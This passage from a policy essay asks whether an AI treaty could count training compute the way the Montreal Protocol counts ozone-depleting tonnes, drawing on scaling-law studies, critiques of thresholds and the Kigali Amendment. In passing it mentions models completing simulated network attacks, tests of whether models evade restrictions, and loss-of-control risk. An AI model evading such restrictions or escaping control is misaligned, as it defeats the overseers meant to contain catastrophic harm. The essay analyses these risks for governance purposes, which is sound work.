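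Dangerous abilities are harder to forecast than efficiency. In the simulated attack, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 completed an average of 11 of the 32 steps, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16, and Mythos Preview completed 22. The average rose fairly steadily, but the share of attempts that completed the whole attack was zero for the first two models and 60% for the third. A forecaster could have projected the average reasonably well and still have missed that jump. It would be safer to set the limit at a number of steps well below 32.

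Tests at intervals during a training run, as in Anthropic's 2023 policy, would catch some errors before it ended. They would not show how much capability later training and better tools could add, so the margin would have to cover those gains too.

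## The case against any single counted quantity

If a model's weighting is uncertain until training ends, a treaty might do better not to weight models at all. Many researchers and officials would rather have governments agree on what developers must do than on how much of any resource they may use.

Much of this criticism goes back to *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) by Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere. Hooker criticized the thresholds that the United States and the European Union had recently adopted. Such thresholds assume that models become riskier at a particular amount of training compute, but Hooker saw no good evidence of such a point and complained that governments had not justified the numbers they chose. Scaling laws predict how well a model will guess the next token, but they are much less reliable for predicting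 when it will acquire a particular skill, dangerous or not. Developers were also getting better performance from the same amount of training compute by cleaning their data, training small models on the output of large ones, and letting models compute for longer before answering.

One of Hooker's examples was Falcon 180B, a 2023 model that Meta's much smaller Llama-3 8B outperformed the following year. By the rule of thumb for training compute, Falcon took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP (180 billion parameters and 3.5 trillion tokens) and the Llama model about 7 × 10²³ (8 billion and 15 trillion). The MIRI draft would have banned Falcon but let inspectors approve the stronger Llama model.

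Hooker's example counts mainly against a fixed threshold, because Meta had newer methods and more data, and its larger Llama-3 model was still better than its smaller one. Hooker proposed thresholds that move with each year's models and an index that combines compute with other signs of risk, which fits that reading. The spread of reasoning models has since strengthened the point about the compute a model uses when answering. Hooker's critique has less force against using compute as a first filter, as Heim and Koessler proposed in the same year.

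A broader objection applies to chips and test scores as well. A kilogram of CFC-11 does the same damage however careful its manufacturer was. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues that the danger from AI depends heavily on how developers behave. The risk of misuse, he says, depends on a developer's safeguards and how well it tests them, and the risk of losing control of a model depends on how carefully the developer trains and inspects it. Two companies could own identical models and pose very different risks if only one guards against theft and watches for misuse. A treaty that counted only models or chips would treat the two companies alike.

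The number would also have to cover dangers that have little in common, such as biological weapons, hacking and loss of control. The ozone treaty counts CFCs and halons separately, even though it deals with only one kind of damage.

### A filter or a limit

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, raised a similar objection in September 2024 when he vetoed a bill that covered only very large and expensive models. He warned that such a law could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He then asked a group of academics for advice.

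Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary", since a law has to define whom it covers. They would use training compute as a first filter to identify, with little effort, the developers that deserve a closer look, but always alongside other measures, such as the number of people who use a model. They also want lawmakers to be able to change the threshold, and to replace the metric itself when it stops working. California's 2025 law kept a threshold of 10²⁶ operations but reserved its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

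One can therefore consistently reject compute as a measure of risk and accept it as a reason for scrutiny. Suppose that developers carry out 50 training runs above some threshold in a year, that two of them produce dangerous models, and that a third dangerous model comes from a smaller run. If the threshold is a filter, evaluators examine 48 harmless models unnecessarily. If it is a ban, those 48 models are never built. Both rules miss the dangerous model from the smaller run. A government could catch more such models by adding a second trigger to the filter, such as a high score on a test of hacking ability. This would require a few more evaluations, whereas each trigger added to a ban would forbid more harmless models.

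A treaty could use a filter in the same way. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty under which exceeding a compute threshold would be allowed but would trigger audits of the model and of the developer's information security and internal governance. An international network of government AI safety institutes would supervise the audits and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable.

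The European think tank CFG proposed a filter that would rise over time. Its *Policy Recommendations for the South Korea AI Safety Summit* chose 10²⁵ FLOP to mark the "unknown frontier", above which nobody yet knew what models could do or how safe they were. Governments would raise the threshold once evaluators had judged models of that size to be safe. MIRI's limits, by contrast, would have to fall, because better methods make a given amount of compute more dangerous.

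However, a filter lacks much of what made ODP-tonnes useful. Governments can't halve a filter over ten years, add up its results for each country or trade parts of it. They still have to agree on what happens once the filter catches a model, and the critics' proposals differ most on this.

### What a treaty could bind instead

The least demanding duty a threshold could trigger is a meeting. Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), a statement with signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. It asks United Nations members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, help with verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. It also calls for mandatory testing before release, independent evaluators with sufficient access, and shared reporting of serious incidents.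 The statement gives no figure for any threshold, but this omission matters less than it would for a ban, since a threshold set too low would only cause an unnecessary meeting. A bigger problem is that the United States and China, which have the most to discuss, were not among the original signatories and so had not agreed to attend.

Amodei's proposals go further, though they are for American legislation, not a treaty. A company would have to assess the risks each time it began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models. Evaluators working inside the company, with roughly an employee's access, would check that its safeguards worked as described. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk. Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable.

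Amodei also wants a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a significantly more capable model to improve the next generation. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that if this rule began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement, however small, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and that of nearly all office work by about three and a half to five months. Anthropic has committed to try a 14-day wait, which by the same model would delay these milestones by about two and four weeks respectively if it continued throughout. Lifland welcomes the idea but wants longer periods. A waiting period would suit a treaty in one respect, because it is counted in days, a unit everyone agrees on.

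Required safeguards could follow a scale of hazards. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), another American proposal, is modeled on biosafety levels, which require stricter protection in laboratories that handle more dangerous germs. Within six months, government agencies would publish levels for AI that cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, along with the safeguards each level requires. Independent examiners would work inside the companies. Biosafety levels show that a regime can protect people without adding anything up, since a laboratory with twice as many vials of a virus does not move up a level.

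Other proposals would ban particular acts. An open letter of September 2025, whose signatories included the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, asked governments for "clear and verifiable red lines". Semafor, which reported the letter in *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter*, thought the United States and China were unlikely to agree to them. The lawyers Martin and Kelly (2026) give the most general defence of the approach in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, arguing that governments can constrain how companies develop and deploy frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

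### The price of giving up the number

Outsiders could confirm some parts of these duties quite easily, but the parts that matter most for safety are usually harder to confirm.

| Duty | What outsiders could confirm | What rivals could dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testing before release | That the test took place, and when | Whether the testers had enough access and tried hard enough |
| Safeguards for each hazard level | That the developer installed them | Whether the model belongs at a higher level |
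| A meeting when a model crosses a capability threshold | That the states met | Whether a secret model crossed it earlier |
| A waiting period | When the company released the model | When the company finished it, and what research it has assisted |
| A power to block dangerous models | That the law exists | Whether the government should have used it |

Under the ozone treaty, a country that reports 1,400 ODP-tonnes against a limit of 1,300 has broken its promise, and other governments can see by how much. There is no comparable figure to settle a dispute in which American evaluators pass an American model and Chinese evaluators think the Americans were too lenient. The two countries would also have trouble telling whether they were making equal sacrifices.

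Some proposals for domestic rules would halt development until auditors accept a safety case, which is a developer's argument that its model will not cause harm or escape control. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) argues that nobody currently knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would therefore rely on unprincipled judgements while under heavy pressure to let development continue. Westover expects that companies would probably carry on dangerously with official approval. A treaty would make this worse, since each government would be judging companies that it wants to win.

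Disputed judgements are easier to handle within one country, because courts can settle them. Amodei wants AI companies to remain liable for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care, even if they obeyed every safety rule, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees. "Reasonable care" is as vague as anything in the proposed treaties, but judges have long experience applying it. No court can force the United States and China to accept its view of what counts as an adequate safety test.

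Governments also could not simply defer to scientists. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, found no real mechanism for reaching scientific consensus on AI policy, although the International AI Safety Report was already collecting the evidence. The United Nations has since set up a scientific panel on AI. The ozone treaty's panel has an easier task because its members can measure chlorine in the stratosphere, whereas a panel on AI would have to say how much testing is enough.

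A government can restrain particular AI models by judgement, without counting anything. According to ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, the Trump administration in effect limited how Anthropic could deploy its Mythos-class models in June 2026, and it asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 for a time. But a rival government could not have worked out a general rule from these two decisions, so it could not have known what to expect in the next case. The international body that OpenAI endorsed that month raises the same problem. It would help the world slow frontier development "when needed", as quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*, but governments in a race will rarely agree on when that is.

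### How the critics can reply

A clear number does not prevent disputes between rivals either, because they can still disagree about the measurement. The United States and the Soviet Union both accepted the Threshold Test Ban Treaty's cap of 150 kilotons, but in the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of probably exceeding it. Many seismologists answered that American analysts were overestimating the Soviet explosions, because the rock under the main Soviet test site transmitted shock waves unusually well.

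A ban on conduct can also be easy to check if outsiders can see the conduct. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that in early 1963 a single number separated the American and Soviet positions on a ban on all nuclear tests, which was how many on-site inspections to allow each year. The Americans wanted seven and the Soviets offered three at most. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that August contains no quota. Instead, it bans tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could detect the other's explosions from a distance, and leaves underground tests alone.

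This history only partly supports the critics. A public release is visible from abroad, so a treaty could require outside testing before every release, and its parties could expect to catch violations. Training a model and using it inside a company are harder to see from abroad, as underground tests were. Inspectors would need much the same access to records to check a waiting period on internal use as to check a cap on research compute.

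Critics can also argue that an exact comparison is worth little if it compares the wrong thing. Two countries might both be at 90% of their compute quotas while one leaves its models open to thieves. An inspector who asks whether the models are secure will get a less precise but more useful answer. Lifland accepts part of this argument and, given the state of the science, sees no way to avoid contested decisions about which models to block. Lifland would still give governments the power to make them, because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the public's interest against their own. For slowing development, though, Lifland and Westover both prefer a cap on research compute, because so much of a safety case is a matter of opinion.

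The critics' position is most convincing when a treaty regulates conduct and leaves the counting to inspectors, as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does. Most of its members promise not to build nuclear weapons, but the treaty does not limit how much plutonium they may own, and Japan lawfully owns more than 40 tonnes. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses a figure of 8 kilograms, roughly what a first bomb might require, to decide how large a loss its inspectors must be able to detect, but that figure is not in the treaty. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the earlier version of MIRI's text, cites this precedent and notes that the details of nuclear inspections were left to separate agreements between each country and the IAEA. It describes its own thresholds as guesses that need further study and suggests that the final treaty might leave them out.

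## Does compute track catastrophic harm?

The case for putting thresholds in a treaty is weaker if the things governments can count have little to do with danger. The ozone treaty's drafters could count tonnes because scientists had connected a tonne of CFC, through several steps, to cases of skin cancer. For AI, the chain runs from compute to capability, then to misuse or a loss of human control, and then to harm. How much of that chain has anyone measured?

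### The ozone chain in September 1987

CFCs escape and carry chlorine into the stratosphere, the chlorine destroys ozone, the thinner ozone layer lets through more ultraviolet light, and the light causes disease. Scientists had quantified all four links by the time countries signed the Protocol, but some of their estimates were much better than others.

The link between ozone and ultraviolet light was the best established. Physicists can measure in a laboratory how ozone absorbs light, and a 1% loss of ozone lets through about 2% more of the wavelengths that damage skin. Epidemiologists had compared skin cancer rates in places with more and less sun, and American scientists expected each 1% loss to cause several per cent more cases of the common skin cancers. In 1987 the EPA projected that unchecked growth in CFCs would cause more than 150 million extra cases of skin cancer among Americans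 born before 2075.

The link from chlorine to ozone loss was harder to quantify. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland had proposed it in 1974, and laboratories had since measured the main reactions, but estimates of the total damage kept changing. The US National Academy of Sciences put the eventual loss at about 16% in 1979 and at only 2–4% in 1984. The models also missed the most dramatic loss. In 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about 40%. *The emergence of human influence on the ozone layer by the 1960s* (Guan, Santer and colleagues, 2026) calls the discovery a shock to the scientific community. Chemists traced the loss to chlorine reactions on the surfaces of cloud particles, which the models had left out. On 16 September 1987, the day of the signing, a NASA aircraft over Antarctica recorded ozone falling steeply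 just where chlorine monoxide rose, but the diplomats in Montreal did not yet have that result.

| Link | Known by September 1987 | Came later |
|---|---|---|
| Emission to stratospheric chlorine | CFCs reach the stratosphere and break up there | A fuller history of older gases, from air trapped in snow |
| Chlorine to ozone loss | Main reactions; a relative weight for each listed substance | Proof of what caused the Antarctic hole; clear evidence of loss at other latitudes |
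| Ozone loss to ultraviolet light | About 2% more damaging light for each 1% of ozone | Long records from instruments on the ground |
| Ultraviolet light to disease | Estimates for the common skin cancers | Firmer evidence on melanoma and cataracts |

The treaty's weights were usable despite a fivefold disagreement about total damage because they were ratios. If a model overstates the harm from CFC-11 by a factor of five, it probably overstates the harm from CFC-113 by a similar factor, so the ratio between them hardly changes. The drafters could therefore estimate the harm from a given amount of each substance, but only relative to the same amount of another.

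But their list was incomplete. Guan and colleagues used a climate model to ask when instruments as good as today's satellites could first have detected human damage to the ozone layer. They ran the model 16 times from slightly different starting conditions to separate the human effect from natural variation. In the upper stratosphere over the tropics, such instruments could have detected the loss in 1957, 17 years before Molina and Rowland's theory. The main cause was carbon tetrachloride, an industrial solvent, which supplied about 56% of the human contribution to ozone-destroying chlorine and bromine in 1960. The 1987 treaty did not control it, and the parties did not add it until 1990.

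### The chain for AI

Researchers can measure something at every link of the AI chain, but the measurements get worse towards the end.

| Link | Available measurements | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Compute to capability | FLOP, error in predicting text, benchmark scores | A forecast of when a particular dangerous skill will appear |
| Capability to misuse or loss of control | Success in simulated attacks, tests of whether models evade restrictions, incident reports | How often either would happen outside a test |
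| Misuse or loss of control to harm | Losses from fraud and hacking | AI's share of those losses; any catastrophe against which to check an estimate |

The middle link depends on how developers behave, as Amodei stresses, so it has no counterpart in chemistry. Data on the last link are poor even for ordinary crime. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) cites the FBI's figure of $2.9 billion lost to business email fraud in 2023, but notes that reports of such attacks rarely disclose which AI model the criminals used.

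Supporters of compute limits mostly argue that governments can easily count and restrict compute. That argument is about enforcement, not whether compute tracks harm. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* questions whether the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP meaningfully separates high-risk systems from the rest.

### How well compute predicts capability

The evidence is best for the first link. A model's pretraining loss is its average error in predicting the next token of text it has not seen, measured before reinforcement learning or any other later training. The scaling laws that connect loss to compute are power laws, as Weng (2026) explains in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*. An early fit by researchers at OpenAI was roughly:

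Loss ∝ compute^(−0.05)

Ten times as much compute therefore reduces loss by about 11%.

Loss measures ability only indirectly. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) uses a more direct measure, scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam in many subjects. It compares these scores with training compute for 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, adjusting for developer and release date. Ten times as much compute multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2, which would raise a model's score from 50% to 69%.

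The strength of the link between compute and scores depends on which models are included. Compute explained 32% of the variation in scores across all 809 models and 45% among those of the major developers. For the best models, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance to compute. That is encouraging for a treaty aimed at the frontier, but the figure comes from the scores of only two models, the best at the start of the period and the best at the end. Among less capable models the relationship is loose. Even after allowing for release date, a single company's models at the 90th percentile of compute efficiency were about 41 times as efficient as its models at the 10th.

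Meanwhile, the compute needed for a fixed level of ability has fallen fast. The first model from a major developer to score 15%, after a correction for guessing, took about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP to train. By the end of the period, a model trained with 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP could reach the same score, a 50-fold reduction. Under the MIRI draft, the first training run would have needed approval from inspectors, while the second would not even have needed a report. A model that scores 15% is not dangerous, but nothing suggests that dangerous abilities are exempt from the trend.

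A FLOP count leaves out much of what drives this decline. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on each combination of public datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Their largest runs used only 10¹⁹ FLOP, and they think careful data selection may matter less in large models. The savings can also come in jumps. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 72% of the efficiency gain they measured, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from LSTMs to transformers.

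### The 2026 acceleration

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's pretraining losses and argued that developers should adopt loss as a shared measure for safety standards. The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's own code. In METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these losses. They report that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until a break in February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after it, or seven times as fast.

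Standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown. Under a power law, small reductions in loss are proportional to the logarithm of the factor by which compute grows. To make loss fall seven times as fast with compute alone, a developer has to raise its yearly growth factor to the seventh power. A company whose pretraining compute had been doubling every year would need to increase it 128-fold a year. OpenAI either increased its compute very suddenly or began to get more out of each FLOP.

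In *gw's Shortform*, a pseudonymous commenter on the forum LessWrong favours a mixture of the two (gw, 2026). According to gw, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research and spare compute at once. This is plausible if pretraining compute had been growing by only 50% a year, because a sevenfold acceleration would then take 17-fold growth, which a company with a backlog might manage once. If gw is right, loss has at least partly followed compute. If the acceleration came mostly from better methods, perhaps found with AI's help, compute has become a much worse guide to loss within a single year. Outsiders can't tell which it was without the FLOP figures for each model.

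The data may also be misleading. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. The post expresses doubt about this but notes that OpenAI's test sample is small and that the company changed how it divides text into tokens along the way.

Before the recent acceleration, models became far more capable with little change in pretraining loss, which is a problem for proposals to limit pretraining. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and the far more capable GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. If those are scores on the Epoch Capabilities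 Index, as they appear to be, the difference equals about a year and a half of progress at the recent rate. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on three of its four measures at about the time reasoning models appeared. The exception was a measure built from a programming test that gives models only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not aimed their reinforcement learning at such conditions. If so, the speed-up was partly specific to certain kinds of work, and a forecaster would need to know what a model had been trained to do as well as how much compute it had used.

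In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but stresses that it is limited because it does not depend on reinforcement learning. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think later training alone could plausibly turn existing pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher. They would still welcome a limit on loss as part of a wider agreement.

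Even a government with a perfect forecast of loss would not know what to fear. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, as saying that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. Pachocki also calls the gap between loss and actionable tests a weakness of the proposal.

### Harm without much compute

Puri's January 2026 study is the most direct attempt to compare compute with harm. Puri collected scores for more than 5,000 downloadable language models and found that the model size needed to reach one middling score had fallen about tenfold in a year. Puri then estimated how much text, sound or imagery had been involved in historical cases of fraud, disinformation and sexual deepfakes, and simulated how much computing a small AI model would need to produce it. Puri varied the assumptions many times and widened the resulting ranges by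 a factor of ten in each direction. In the simulations, consumer-grade hardware could produce the material for nearly all the cases.

For comparison, Puri estimated the compute behind five legitimate tasks:

| Task | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Transcribing a day of calls at a 20-seat call centre | 10¹³–10¹⁴ |
| Screening a day's email at a firm of 1,000 people | 10¹⁴–10¹⁵ |
| Recognising objects during four hours of automated driving | 10¹⁶–10¹⁷ |
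| Predicting the structures of 559 proteins | 10¹⁷–10¹⁸ |
| Training an advertising recommendation system | 10¹⁸–10¹⁹ |

Puri concludes that each of these needs more compute than any of the harmful campaigns, so a threshold low enough to stop the campaigns would disrupt a great deal of ordinary business and research. The claim about compute looks too strong. At two operations per parameter per token, Puri's own assumptions imply that the disinformation campaign would take between 10¹⁶ and 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, far more than the call centre or the email screening. The recommendation system does need more compute than that campaign. The policy conclusion still holds, because every figure in the table is at least a thousand times below 10²² FLOP, the lowest threshold in the MIRI draft.

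However, these figures describe the compute needed to *run* a model, while most proposed thresholds apply to training. Training a model with 7 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens takes about 8 × 10²² FLOP, so MIRI's inspectors would have had to approve it. A limit on training could therefore slow the arrival of better small models, though it could not recall the ones people have already downloaded.

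Conclusions about fraud also may not apply to catastrophic harm. Puri cites an experiment in which models with as few as 7 billion parameters were about as politically persuasive as many larger ones. For harms like this, compute beyond a fairly low level seems to add little. Taking over a company's network or designing a weapon may be different, because these require completing many difficult steps in a row. Puri suggests that somebody could design a deadly pathogen with very little compute, but the persuasion experiment did not test this.

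### Compute spent running models

The European Union's AI Act, the revoked American executive order and Britain's emerging code of practice all use training compute to decide which models deserve attention. Ansari (2026) reviewed all three in *Beyond Training* and found that none addresses inference. As an example of what they miss, Ansari describes an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers at once, but only 10²⁴ in one that computes for longer before answering. Ansari cites no source for the hundredfold difference, so it is best read as an illustration.

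Ansari argues that, because of gains made after training, the idea that training compute determines capability is "empirically false at the frontier". This claim and the finding that compute explains 80–90% of frontier performance mostly concern different periods, so they conflict less than they seem to. Mertens and colleagues' data end in March 2025, when reasoning models were new. The researchers also calculated compute from parameters and training tokens, which leaves out reinforcement learning and inference. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, OpenAI's small reasoning model o1-mini already scores slightly higher than GPT-4.5, the much larger model that came top in Mertens and colleagues' data.

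Simply adding inference to the count would not help much. In the simulated network attack that Anterola and colleagues used, a larger token budget made models noticeably more successful. But for a model with 100 billion active parameters, an attempt that uses 100 million tokens takes only about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 1/500,000 of a 10²⁵ FLOP training run. A national total for inference would consist almost entirely of ordinary use, so a dangerous attempt would be too small to notice.

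Inspectors could instead watch what people do with models. Ansari examines 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference and judges that the technical basis for 15 of them is already in commercial use. None is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the models itself, which is the case a treaty has to cover.

### Can there be a treaty without a causal model?

The evidence indicates that, with the methods available at a given time, more compute produces more capable models, and the best models so far have needed a great deal of it. But nobody has shown how much more likely a catastrophe becomes when a developer uses ten times as much compute.

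A treaty need not wait for such a model, since earlier treaties did not. The Montreal Protocol's preamble calls its limits precautionary measures, and the parties adopted them while scientists still disagreed about the size of the problem and the cause of the Antarctic ozone hole. START capped American and Soviet warheads, although nobody had a formula for calculating the probability of war from the number of warheads.

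Governments relied less on precaution in 1987 than they would have to for AI. Scientists already knew that the listed substances depleted ozone and roughly how they compared, so governments needed precaution only for the remaining questions, such as whether to act before anyone had proved large losses. Later, the parties could reasonably apply the highest ODP in an uncertain range because the ranges were narrow. Proposed caps on training runs span a factor of a thousand, and the lowest would forbid models that millions of people have used without disaster. Governments can also cite precaution for or against a cap, since one that fears foreign hackers may think it reckless to give up AI that could defend its networks.

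Precaution can therefore justify a ceiling that governments choose by judgement, as MIRI does. It cannot supply an exchange rate. A treaty with national quotas has to treat a FLOP in one country as equivalent to a FLOP in another, and for that the parties need to know at least the shape of the relationship between compute and harm. A simple version would be:

Expected harm from a run = k × (training compute)^p

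Here *k* stands for everything else that matters, including methods, safeguards and access. If *p* is 1, ten runs of 10²⁴ FLOP are together as dangerous as one run of 10²⁵, and governments can add up compute as they add up ODP-tonnes. If *p* is 2, the ten smaller runs together are a tenth as dangerous as the large one. If *p* is 0.5, they are about three times as dangerous. MIRI's fear of a single decisive model implies almost no danger below some size and a great deal above it. Puri's cases suggest a low *p* for fraud and propaganda. No one has estimated *p* for any catastrophic harm, and it may well differ between biological weapons, hacking and loss of control.

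A usable harm model would have to predict, before a training run begins, how likely the finished system is to gain a particular dangerous ability, including through later training and heavier use. It would also have to estimate how much that ability raises the chance of a particular harm under given safeguards. Its error margins would have to be narrow enough for two rival governments to act on the same figure, and some of its predictions would have to be about events common enough that the model could be proved wrong.

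Guan and colleagues write only about ozone, but their result suggests where to look for such events. Human damage was detectable in the upper stratosphere in the 1950s because natural variation there is small. The total amount of ozone overhead matters most for people on the ground, but its natural variation that decade was at least twice as large as the loss. National cybercrime figures also rise and fall for many reasons unrelated to AI. Controlled trials that compare the same people's success at a task with and without a model would show an effect much sooner. Researchers would still have to extrapolate from those trials to a catastrophe nobody has observed. The ozone models of the early 1980s had far better data but failed to predict what was happening over Antarctica.

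## How the ozone treaty changed its unit in Kigali

A treaty's count can stop covering the damage even when the science behind it is sound. This happened to the ozone treaty when industry replaced CFCs and HCFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which are now common in refrigerators, air conditioners and asthma inhalers. HFCs contain no chlorine or bromine, so they do almost no harm to the ozone layer. The Protocol didn't list them, so a country could make any amount without adding to its ODP-tonnes. But HFCs trap heat, some thousands of times as strongly as the same weight of carbon dioxide.

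Governments and companies created the demand for HFCs by giving up ozone-depleting chemicals, as the treaty required. By 2016 world consumption of HFCs was growing by 10–15% a year, according to *The Kigali Amendment* (2026), a tenth-anniversary note from the Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty. Consumption was growing mainly because HFCs were replacing CFCs and HCFCs, but also because the number of cooling appliances was rising.

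### Two ways to rank the same gases

To limit HFCs, the parties needed a weight other than the ODP. They took one from climate policy, the global warming potential (GWP):

GWP of a gas = warming effect of a kilogram of the gas over a chosen period ÷ warming effect of a kilogram of carbon dioxide over the same period

The treaty uses a period of 100 years, and another period would give different numbers. Tonnes multiplied by GWP give tonnes of CO₂-equivalent, just as tonnes multiplied by ODP give ODP-tonnes. The annexes of the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* now contain both weights for the main CFCs and HCFCs:

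| Gas | ODP | GWP |
|---|---|---|
| CFC-12 | 1.0 | 10,900 |
| HCFC-22 | 0.055 | 1,810 |
| HCFC-141b | 0.11 | 725 |
| HCFC-142b | 0.065 | 2,310 |
| HFC-32 | none | 675 |
| HFC-134a | none | 1,430 |
| HFC-125 | none | 3,500 |
| HFC-23 | none | 14,800 |

Foam makers have used both HCFC-141b and HCFC-142b, and which gas counts as worse depends on the unit. HCFC-141b is 1.7 times as harmful as HCFC-142b by ODP, but HCFC-142b is 3.2 times as harmful by GWP. If a country gave up 100 tonnes of HCFC-141b, its ODP limit would allow it 169 tonnes of HCFC-142b instead. Its ODP-tonnes would stay the same, but the warming effect would rise more than fivefold, from 72,500 to about 391,000 tonnes of CO₂-equivalent.

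For some years the ODP was nevertheless a fair guide to climate damage. A manufacturer that replaced CFC-12 with the same weight of HFC-134a cut the warming effect by 87%. IGSD's *Montreal Protocol Is Successfully Tackling Climate Threat After Saving Ozone Layer* (2026), a fact sheet from an advocacy institute, cites an estimate that the fall in emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals will avoid 0.5–1°C of warming by mid-century. The ODP stopped being a fair guide when many makers of air conditioners replaced HCFC-22 with R-410A, a half-and-half mixture of HFC-32 and HFC-125. That reduced their ODP-tonnes to zero, but the mixture's GWP is about 2,090, 15% higher than that of HCFC-22.

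### What the parties agreed

In October 2016, in Kigali, Rwanda, the parties adopted an amendment that put 18 HFCs into a new Annex F, with a GWP for each. *Kigali Amendment*, a page from the fluorocarbon industry association EFCTC, notes that these values come from the 2007 assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Like the ODPs, the GWPs stay fixed until the parties decide to change them.

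The arithmetic is the same as for CFCs, with a different weight:

Calculated HFC consumption = sum of (GWP × consumption in tonnes)

A country that consumes 1,000 tonnes of HFC-134a and 400 tonnes of HFC-125 has a total of 2.83 million tonnes of CO₂-equivalent. If it replaces all the HFC-134a with the same weight of HFC-32, the total falls 27%, to about 2.08 million.

Most developed countries had to stay within 90% of their baselines from 2019 and 60% from 2024, and they must reach 15% by 2036. Most developing countries had to freeze their consumption in 2024 and must reduce it to 20% of their baselines by 2045. Ten countries with very hot climates begin in 2028 and have until 2047 to reach 15%. No country has to give up HFCs entirely.

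If Annex C gives no GWP for an HCFC, the treaty sets the value at zero until the parties agree on one. For uncertain ODPs, by contrast, it uses the highest value. The zero default does little harm because HCFCs have their own limits in ODP-tonnes, and their GWPs matter mainly for calculating HFC baselines, where a zero makes a country's allowance smaller. Every HFC in Annex F has a GWP. The same default would be much riskier in an AI treaty that applied it to current activity, because any new type of chip would count as zero until governments agreed on its weight.

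HFC-23 needed a different kind of rule because factories produce it unintentionally when they make HCFC-22, so limiting what they make for sale would do little to reduce it. Since 2020, governments have had to ensure that these factories destroy their HFC-23 emissions "to the extent practicable". Governments must also work out each plant's emissions, including leaks and vented gas. This is more practical than measuring CFC emissions would have been, because HFC-23 comes mostly from a small number of chemical plants.

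Even so, this count has performed badly. *Emissions of HFC-23 do not reflect commitments made under the Kigali Amendment* (2024) uses atmospheric measurements to estimate that the world emitted about 14,000 tonnes in 2023, down from a peak of 17,300 tonnes in 2019 but five times what governments had reported for 2021. At a GWP of 14,800, the 2023 emissions equal about 207 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the parties were still discussing the gap when they met again in Kigali in November 2026, and they asked their scientific panel for more analysis.

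### Why the older gases kept their limits

The amendment left the existing limits weighted by ODP. In UNEP's text of Article 3, ODP remains the normal weight, and GWP is used only for the HFC rules and a few related calculations. The treaty contains no reason for this, but several are plausible.

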